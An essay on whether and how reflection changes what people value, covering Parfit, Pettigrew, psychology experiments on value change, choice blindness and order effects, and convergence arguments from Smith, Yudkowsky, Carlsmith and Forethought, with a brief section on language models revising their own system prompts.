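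The young man acts as a realistic agent would. He can't be sure of keeping his goal, so he makes its success independent of what he will want later. Suppose in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she may feel that the older man cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man. This fits Parfit's view that part of what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as lasting memories, intentions and ideals. These links can weaken over the years, and the older man may have few to the young man who asked for the promise. But the older man is also her husband, and he might reasonably complain that someone with less experience of life has taken the decision away from him.

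The story is persuasive partly because many readers sympathise with the young man's ideals. In a reversed version, he despises the peasants and fears that age will soften him, so he signs a document that will evict them all and makes his wife promise not to revoke it. Few people would think his youthful contempt should overrule his later kindness. So the original story does not show that earlier values have more authority than later ones.

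In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people should consult their past, present and future selves. Each self has its own utility function, and the person gives each one a weight. The overall utility of an option is then a weighted sum:

U(option) = the sum, over every self *i*, of weight*ᵢ* × *uᵢ*(option)

The table applies this to the nobleman, using invented utilities and only two selves.

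| Option | Young man's utility | Older man's utility | Total if the young man's weight is 0.6 | Total if the young man's weight is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Keep the land | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

If the young man's values have a weight of 0.6 and the older man's 0.4, he should give the land away. If we reverse the weights, he should keep it, though the margin is small. The result depends on being able to compare the two men's utilities, as it did for the paperclip maker. Pettigrew recognises this problem and argues that such comparisons are possible.

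Pettigrew argues that past selves can have a claim on the present self because of the sacrifices they made, even though they are no longer around to be pleased or disappointed. For instance, a woman might go without holidays throughout her twenties to save for a boat and then lose interest in sailing. She would have the money only because her younger self gave up those holidays, so she may owe that self's wishes some consideration in deciding how to spend it.

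Giving weight to future selves is riskier when the choice determines what those selves will want. If the paperclip maker gives its future self a weight of more than 0.1, it should switch to drawing circles, because more than a tenth of 1,000 is more than 100. Someone who followed this method could justify almost any change by picking a new goal that was easy enough to satisfy. Gandhi could avoid the pill by giving no weight to the killer he would become. But he would presumably do so because killing horrifies him, so his present values would still determine the choice by setting the weights.

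Weights of this kind also don't depend on why a person's values changed. Suppose the older nobleman wants to revoke the document because he has seen peasants in the next district lose their new land to moneylenders within a year. He may simply know more about how to help the peasants live better, which is what the young man wanted. If he wants to revoke it because he has grown used to the income, he has abandoned that aim, and his wife has much better grounds for holding him to the document. A Humean could explain the difference by saying that what the moneylenders did is relevant to something the young man already wanted. A non-naturalist could say that the peasants' welfare is worth wanting at any age, and would side with them even against a man who had never cared about them.

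## Experiments on values under reflection

The nobleman and the wife who values obedience are invented, so whoever tells their stories can decide how reflection affects them. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out how it affects real people, mostly by measuring what people report. Bardi and Goodwin, for example, define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire. A high rating for equality doesn't show whether the person wants equality for its own sake or to reduce crime.

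### Showing people a conflict in their values

From 1966, the psychologist Milton Rokeach ran experiments at Michigan State University in which students ranked lists of values. Rokeach defined "terminal values" as desirable end states, such as freedom or a comfortable life, and "instrumental values" as desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest. This differs slightly from the distinction between ends and means, because someone may want to be honest for its own sake and may want a comfortable life only so that she can paint.

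Rokeach tried to change students' attitudes by making them aware of inconsistencies they already had. Other researchers had tried to change people's attitudes by getting them to act against their values, or by telling them that people they cared about disagreed with them. Many of Rokeach's students ranked freedom high and equality low. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), he told these students that they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that opponents of civil rights showed the largest gap between the two values.

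Students who received this message later ranked equality higher, on average, than students in a control group, and the difference lasted for more than a year. Months after the session, Rokeach also tested the students' behaviour with a letter from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, inviting them to join. Those who had received the message were more likely to respond. They had no obvious reason to connect the letter with the experiment, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the result.

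It is less clear that the students had corrected a mistake. In a thesis on the procedure, McLellan separates three kinds of information the students received: their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation of both. The rankings were facts, but the interpretation was open to dispute. A student might put freedom first because she thinks everyone's freedom matters more than equal incomes. Her ranking would be consistent, but the experimenter would still tell her she was selfish, and she might move equality up her list to feel better about herself.

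Rokeach's own theory allows for this. He thought that people change when their behaviour makes them dissatisfied with themselves, not whenever two of their beliefs conflict. Researchers in this tradition later proposed that people change only in ways that protect their self-esteem. If so, the procedure brings people's values closer to their self-image, whether or not that self-image is a good one.

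### Asking people for their reasons

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suspected that people seldom have reasons ready for their values, because nearly everyone around them shares those values and few question them. In their first experiment, participants who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, they did so only if the researchers had not given them support for the values.

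A third experiment found the effect across several kinds of personality and compared the ratings with participants' attitudes on related topics. Among people who readily adjust their behaviour to suit those around them, the new ratings predicted those attitudes less well than the old ones had. This counts against the idea that these people had discovered what they really valued. If a woman had discovered how much equality matters to her, her new rating should have predicted her views on equal pay at least as well as her old one did.

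People who can't justify a value have not necessarily discovered that it is baseless. Someone who wants equality for its own sake will not find a further purpose that it serves, just as Hume's man could not find one for avoiding pain. She might still be able to describe what makes equality worth wanting, and if she can't do so on the spot when a psychologist asks, that is only weak evidence that there is nothing to describe.

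Analysing reasons can also lead people away from what they want. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people often struggle to explain their feelings, and so may settle on reasons that are easy to put into words. In their experiment, students looked at several posters and chose one to take home. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose different ones from the other students, and were less satisfied with their choices some weeks later.

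The later satisfaction shows that analysis had made these students worse at choosing, since they presumably wanted posters they would go on liking. There is no such check for someone who lowers her rating of equality, because she might be content with her new view even if equality is worth wanting.

Maio also tried attacking a value directly. In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, he recalls writing a couple of pages against equality, using examples such as hiring quotas. He remembers ratings moving by something like 30% to 50% of the scale, though he had thought people might be too attached to equality for this to have much effect.

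People resist such attacks better if they have prepared for them. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that participants who had produced their own defence of equality were less persuaded by a message against it. In a second experiment, participants resisted most when they had both produced a defence and read reasons the researchers gave them. The preparation worked by helping them think of more counterarguments. The same exercise could presumably strengthen the nobleman's generosity or, in the reversed version of his story, his contempt for the peasants. A value that survives an attack after this preparation is therefore not necessarily a good one.

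Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that people who thought about reasons for equality later behaved in a more egalitarian way than people whom the researchers had only reminded of the value. This effect doesn't require a change in what people want for its own sake, since someone may already care about equality and act on it more often after thinking about why it matters.

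### A class on the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied behaviour outside the laboratory. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers collected 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from the weeks before and after the class.

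Schwitzgebel (2021) reports in *Yep, It Replicates!* that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25%, or by about a ninth, in the group that studied meat. There was no such fall in the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* adds that meat-eating showed no sign of recovering in the two months for which the researchers had data.

A second study also found that meat purchases fell. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half of them also watched a video with footage from factory farms.

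These studies do not show how much of the change came from the arguments. In the second study, 39% of students accepted an invitation to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the figure ranged from zero in some discussion groups to 81% in another, and teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely factor. All the groups had read the same article, so its argument can't explain the differences between them, though some groups may have had better discussions.

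The charity group controls well for the time of year and for the effects of taking a philosophy class. It does not show what the students would have done after reading and discussing an equally skilful defence of eating meat. If they had then bought more meat, we would have to conclude that students tend to move in whatever direction a class pushes them.

Receipts also cannot show whether anyone's terminal preferences changed, because students could have bought less meat with or without such a change. A student who already cared about animal suffering might have learned how factory farms treat animals and stopped buying chicken, much as Hume would stop wanting the fruit once he learned how it tasted. Another student might have started to care about animals for their own sake.

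### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues have shown how easily people can find reasons for a view they never held. In a 2005 study, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some who missed a swap explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

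In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. Participants filled in a survey on a clipboard, and a hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements they had answered. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor private emails might then see her agreement marked beside a statement that they should. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

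Such mistakes can change later preferences. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. They were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the researchers had led them to think they had chosen it. Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect on political attitudes in 2018. In their first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the answers the researchers had altered. A week later, participants' attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

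*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) had already suggested how people can sincerely offer such explanations. It argued that people can't observe the actual causes of their own responses, so they usually explain them using general ideas about what would plausibly cause such responses.

These findings make the other experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a woman opposes email monitoring, is tricked into believing she said she favoured it, and explains why she does. A week later she is more favourable to it and can give reasons. Her new view may seem to her the result of careful thought, even though it began with a trick. So the fact that Rokeach's students kept their new rankings for months does not show that they had corrected a mistake. Being able to explain those rankings well would not show it either, because giving arguments made the effect of the trick stronger.

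The woman's new attitude may still be genuine. Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* discusses the philosopher Richard Moran's view that people can gain authority over their attitudes by deliberating about them. On a view like this, she may have made up her mind in favour of monitoring while defending it. But people can make up their minds badly, so this would not show that her new attitude is better than the old one.

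Colburn's test for covert influence suggests that if she learns about the trick, she can ask whether the arguments she gave still persuade her. If they do, the trick led her to consider a position she might otherwise have ignored. If they don't, her new attitude depended on a false belief about her own opinion, and she has good reason to give up that attitude.

These results do not show that all values are this fragile. People rarely have much at stake in judging a stranger's face, and on political questions they corrected about half of the altered answers. A father would presumably notice if he read that he had rated his children's welfare as unimportant.

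### Revising a choice or the rule it breaks

To separate corrections from effects of the procedure, researchers need to know how much people would change for no good reason. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment that helps measure this. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six rules to choose between gambles for them. The rules were axioms from decision theory, including transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. On average, about 85% of participants wanted each rule.

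Participants then chose between gambles for real money. For example, the first gamble offered a 20% chance of $10, the second a 40% chance of $6, and the third a 20% chance of $7. Someone might choose the first gamble when all three were available but the second when the third was removed. This breaks a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing an option a person did not choose should not change her choice. The third gamble is worse than the first, so it is hard to see why its presence should matter.

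When participants broke a rule they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict. The participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and changed nothing in 37%.

The researchers also offered participants absurd rules, such as one that required someone who preferred A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about 10% wanted each of these rules, so participants were not just accepting every rule they were offered.

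In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data, using the absurd rules for a stricter test. If people revise their choices because they recognise a mistake, they should do so more often to fit a sensible rule than to fit an absurd one. The reanalysis gave clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

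They then tested the second of these rules on 451 people online. 78% wanted the sensible rule, but 51% also wanted its absurd opposite. People who had endorsed and broken the sensible rule changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the absurd rule. If the procedure by itself leads people to change their choices in 7% of cases, it would account for about a third of the apparent corrections. This is only a rough estimate, because people who endorse an absurd rule may be less attentive than other participants.

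Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better by comparison, so they left the absurd ones out. They let everyone revise their choices, including people who had never endorsed the rules. They also used pairs of gambles that might give people a reason to break a rule. In the pair below, one random draw determines what both gambles pay, and each column shows one possible result of the draw.

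| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so one of the axioms requires people to choose the first. But anyone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that the other gamble would have paid €30. The axiom covers only the money, so a person who wants to avoid that regret for its own sake might reasonably choose the second.

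Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed her choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if she kept her choices and rejected the rule. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, but not for the rule in the example.

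These experiments use choices between sums of money, which most people want as a means to other things, so they do not test whether reflection changes terminal preferences. They suggest that many people accept some standards of coherence for their preferences, and that some will change a choice when they see that it violates one. But when a standard conflicts with something a person cares about, such as avoiding regret, she may decide that the standard is wrong.

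### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt, and the model drafted, tested and adopted new versions until it declared that it had finished or reached a limit, usually 20 rounds. Across the 54 runs, the values stated in the prompts stayed largely stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, although 22 runs dropped words for at least one core value. The stopping point depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. These findings concern the wording of the prompts,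 not the models' behavior. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 rounds and kept the same words for its values, but in 20 comparisons of answers produced with earlier and later GPT-4o prompts, a blind judge showed no reliable preference. The stability is also weak evidence that the models had examined and endorsed these values, because the final prompts of the five models that Stroganov could still test resembled what each model stated when asked about its values directly, without any rewriting.

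*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied instructions that tell a coding agent how to work, such as to prefer bold changes over safe ones. When agents were allowed to revise these instructions, the performance gap between agents with different starting values shrank, because those with the best-performing values did worse than before and those with the worst-performing values did better. These "values" were guidance for completing programming tasks, so the result concerns means rather than terminal preferences.

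## Whether reflection leads different agents to the same values

Rokeach's students moved in the same direction, but they had all heard the same message from the same experimenter, so his results don't show whether people who reflected at length without anyone guiding them would come to want the same things. Philosophers call such agreement *convergence*. It matters to anyone who thinks that what people should want depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. On that view, if all ideal reasoners would reach the same terminal preferences, and counting grass would not be among them, the man who counts grass should want something else, even if nothing he now cares about gives him a reason to change. If ideal reasoners would not converge, he might still want to count grass after ideal reflection.

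### Smith's argument from 1994

A person's desires can be general, coherent and well informed and still be peculiar to her. One man might care about preserving old buildings and another about replacing them, without either being inconsistent. If neither man is open to criticism, preserving old buildings is desirable relative to one of them and not to the other. Smith wanted to avoid this result in *The Moral Problem*, because he thought that moral facts must give everyone reasons, whatever they want. He therefore added the condition that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire it.

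Smith required convergence among all possible agents, because actual people might agree only because they happened to start out alike. He imagined that everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. If their agreement were enough to make pleasure good, then something else would have been good had everyone started out wanting that instead.

Coherence could not produce such convergence, as the two men show, and neither could better information about what causes what. Smith relied instead on people's beliefs about what is desirable:

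1. An ideal reasoner's desires match her beliefs about what is desirable.
2. Ideal reasoners who tested those beliefs by argument would all end up with the same ones.
3. So ideal reasoners would all end up with the same desires.

He supported step 2 partly by predicting that, as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking, moral arguments would improve and people would lose confidence in claims that the arguments did not support. He also thought that ideal reasoners must be able to discover any basic moral facts by reflection. If even they could not find these facts, the facts could not help people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do.

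### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now thinks he never established step 2. The arguments he had in mind use the method of reflective equilibrium, and its results are only as credible as the judgements people begin with. Smith sums up this problem as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

He illustrates it with two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names echo Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose they discuss a policy that would leave one man in agony and give a million others a moment of mild pleasure. Shinger may say that people who object to the policy have failed to grasp how large a million is. Shcanlon may reply that the man in agony could reasonably reject any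 principle allowing it. Each has coherent views and an explanation of where the other goes wrong.

It would be circular to define the ideal reasoner as whichever of them began with credible premises. To know which premises are credible, we would need to know what is desirable, and we were supposed to learn what is desirable from the convergence of ideal reasoners. In 1994, Smith tried to exclude people who showed group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either fault without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. For example, Shinger is arrogant to dismiss Shcanlon's premises only if those premises deserve to be taken seriously.

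Smith acknowledges that error theory becomes more attractive if morality requires convergence and there is no good argument for expecting it. He has turned instead to his argument from the nature of agency.

Smith invented both philosophers and could choose what they concluded, so the story does not show that ideal reasoners would disagree. A realist can insist that one of them is mistaken, but cannot identify the mistake by pointing to incoherence or ignorance. Anyone who predicts convergence has to explain what would lead such people to agree.

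### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) makes a proposal that requires less agreement. Yudkowsky asks what goal builders should give a superintelligent AI if they could reliably give it any goal. He rejects a fixed list of moral principles, because the builders might choose badly and later generations would be stuck with the result. He proposes instead that the AI predict what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI should then act where these predicted wishes agree.

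In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but he is really acting out of hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, his earlier plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred would not include killing Steve.

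Fred's case is easy because his present ideals already condemn his hatred. To handle harder cases, Yudkowsky suggests three measures:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far they contradict one another, as when someone would want a banana only if he didn't have one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now.

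Yudkowsky measures agreement by how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as by how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wants the AI to require more agreement before it brings something about than before it prevents something. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, he thinks that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Where people's wishes diverge, he wants the AI to leave their options open.

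He revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He decided that these rules for weighing agreement should not bind the AI from the start, since a poor initial rule might then be too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky doubts that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find. He also allows that different starting definitions of a person's wishes might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of them that gave people a good world to live in. This is a reasonable attitude for someone trying to avoid disaster, but it doesn't settle what a person should want when these definitions differ.

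People who develop together are more likely to agree, but that doesn't make their agreement more trustworthy. Children who grow up together come to share an accent, for example, which doesn't show that the accent is correct. If the wife who values obedience and her neighbours would agree after centuries of conversation, we would still need to know whether they had persuaded one another or had only become more alike.

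### Choosing a way to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related problem in a 2021 essay on the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He finds the view attractive but asks which idealised version should count. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that perform a computation the present Carlsmith cannot understand. Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies. The being says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but he cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or simply become alien to him.

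He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it would afterwards say that it had opened her eyes. Before reading it, she might call it brainwashing. A realist can say that the novel improves her values only if egoism is correct. An anti-realist has no independent truth to appeal to, and so must decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding such questions:

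- *Use a procedure that does not depend on the person's attitudes, such as giving her full information.* But if Hume is right that facts cannot tell her what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them will not resolve her conflicts. It will not tell her, for example, how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition.
- *Use the procedure she now favours.* But she may be torn between several, or favour one that she would reject on seeing where it led. It is also unclear why her preferences about how to reflect should overrule everything else she cares about.
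- *Use the procedure she would favour after ideal reflection.* This is circular unless we already know what ideal reflection is. Nor is it enough that a procedure would win her approval afterwards, since a competent brainwasher could make sure of that.

Carlsmith thinks many procedures might still lead to a lot of the same values. He doubts, for instance, that any plausible idealised version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. Where the versions disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to listen to, and that he partly creates his values by choosing.

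This fits people like the music student and the cult recruit well, since each has to decide whether to trust a later self. But if the choice itself sets the standard, it is hard to see how anyone could choose badly, and Carlsmith admits he has not worked out how such choices avoid being arbitrary. Realists can say that a good procedure is one that leads to the truth about value, but they cannot use this to identify a good procedure unless they already know some of that truth, which is the same circularity that defeated Smith's argument.

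### Whether whole societies would agree

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that most people probably would not eventually both agree on the correct view of what is good and be moved to act on it, even with superintelligent AI advisers and no disaster to interrupt them.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may be mostly about means. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences are good will both want to cure diseases. If they could design lives exactly as they liked, the first might aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might find little of value in such lives.

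People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many societies have also come to value democracy and reject slavery, but Forethought doubts that this shows they are steadily approaching the truth. Modern people judge history by modern values, so recent changes will look like progress to them. Trade, war and the economic advantages of liberal societies may explain the changes.

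Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but may end up far apart if they walk a hundred miles. We can model this as a random walk in which each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction. After *n* steps, the typical distance between two people who started together is √(2*n*), which is 10 units after 50 steps and 100 units after 5,000.

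But reflection might not be random. Suppose two people start 100 units apart, and each step takes both of them halfway towards the same point. After ten steps they will be about 0.1 units apart. So whether more reflection would separate people or bring them together depends on whether good arguments lead everyone towards the same values, and we can't learn that from the comparison with walking.

Forethought's main argument has separate cases for realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, the correct view may strike most people as alien. They might believe it without caring about it, or, if believing it would make them care, they might prefer not to find out. If anti-realism is true, nothing guarantees that people with different starting points and ways of reflecting will reach the same values. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which of countless possible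 experiences are the most pleasant.

The argument is more convincing about exact agreement than about rough agreement. Forethought needs exact agreement because it holds that even small differences in values could prevent the future from achieving most of its potential value. Criticising the man who counts grass would require only that ideal reasoners all found something better to do with a life, even if they disagreed about what.

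### The same arguments in a different order

Even one person's values might depend on which arguments she heard first, just as the actress's wish for fame might depend on which facts she learned first. Suppose a woman is deciding how much strangers matter to her for their own sake compared with her family. We can represent her view as a number between 0, where only her family matters, and 1, where only strangers do. She starts at 0.5 and will hear two arguments. One is that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, which supports 0.8. The other is that love requires putting some people first, which supports 0.2.

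She is fairly open-minded, but she rejects any argument whose conclusion is more than 0.4 away from her present view, because it seems far-fetched to her. When she accepts an argument, she moves halfway towards its conclusion.

| | Hears about pain first | Hears about love first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one argument | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After both arguments | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After hearing both many times | Close to 0.8 | Close to 0.2 |

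If she hears the argument about pain first, she moves to 0.65. The argument about love is now 0.45 away, so she rejects it, and going over both arguments again moves her closer to 0.8. If she hears the argument about love first, she rejects the one about pain and ends up near 0.2. Either way, she has heard the same arguments, and her final view is stable.

She could avoid the effect in this example by considering both arguments together before changing her mind, but nobody can hold every argument about how to live in mind at once. If she learned that the other order would have led her to a different view, she should probably become less confident in her own. But this would not show her which order was better, because at 0.8 she would still find the argument about love far-fetched.

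### Order effects among philosophers

Professional philosophers show a short-term version of this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of hypothetical cases influenced philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. They tested possible remedies in a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

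In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, the person pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating.

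| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |

The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on these cases or who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

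Wording also affected philosophers' choices. Participants chose between rescue plans for a disaster that would otherwise kill, in one version, 800 people. One plan would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions mentioned how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they mentioned how many would be saved. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a later experiment in which this kind of wording again influenced moral philosophers. A simpler contrast between saving and killing had a significant effect only on laypeople, so expertise may reduce the influence of wording in some cases.

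The evidence is less clear on whether order changes the general principles that philosophers accept. In the 2012 study, the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, was endorsed by 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first and 46% of those who saw Push first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is not a significant difference.

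These experiments measured judgements made within minutes of each other, not what philosophers want for its own sake after years of thought. They show that training and a little extra reflection don't reliably remove the influence of order. That influence can also be hard to correct for. Philosophers whose choices depended on the words "die" and "saved" could see that both descriptions fit the same outcomes, but someone who learns that order affected her view of Switch still has to work out which order misled her, if either did.

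### What different results would imply

Unlimited reflection could have any of three results:

- All agents reach the same terminal preferences.
- Each agent reaches one stable set of preferences, but the sets differ.
- Even a single agent could reach several different stable sets.

If reflection would lead all agents to the same preferences, an anti-realist could criticise the man who counts grass almost as firmly as a realist could. This would not prove realism, because agents might agree without having discovered an independent fact. Nearly everyone likes sweet food, and our shared biology explains this without any fact that sweetness is worth wanting. Agreement between humans and intelligent insects with a very different evolutionary history would be better evidence for realism, since shared biology could not explain it. But something about reasoning or agency might lead both to the same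 preferences, as Smith hopes, without any values that exist independently of agents. Even if all ideal reasoners converged, we could not infer what every intelligent machine would want, because, if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could be very good at planning without being ideal in this sense.

If reflection would lead each agent to one stable set of values, but different agents to different sets, anti-realists could still say that each person has something to discover about what she should want. But they would have to accept, as Street does, that a perfectly coherent eccentric makes no mistake. Realists would say that some of these agents are wrong. Smith notes that Sarah McGrath has described forms of moral realism that do not require convergence, although he thinks realists who share his view of moral reasons should reject them. Realists who do not require convergence would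 have to explain why anyone should trust her own reflection when others who reason just as carefully reach different conclusions.

If a single agent could reach several stable sets of preferences, an anti-realist who relies on idealised preferences would often have at most a partial answer about what that agent should want. The woman who weighs strangers against her family could end up with a weight near 0.2 or near 0.8, but she would still care about both. An anti-realist can say that she would be mistaken to give up either concern, and that the exact balance is hers to choose. A realist can hold that one balance is correct, but would have to admit that she might find it only if she hears the right argument first.
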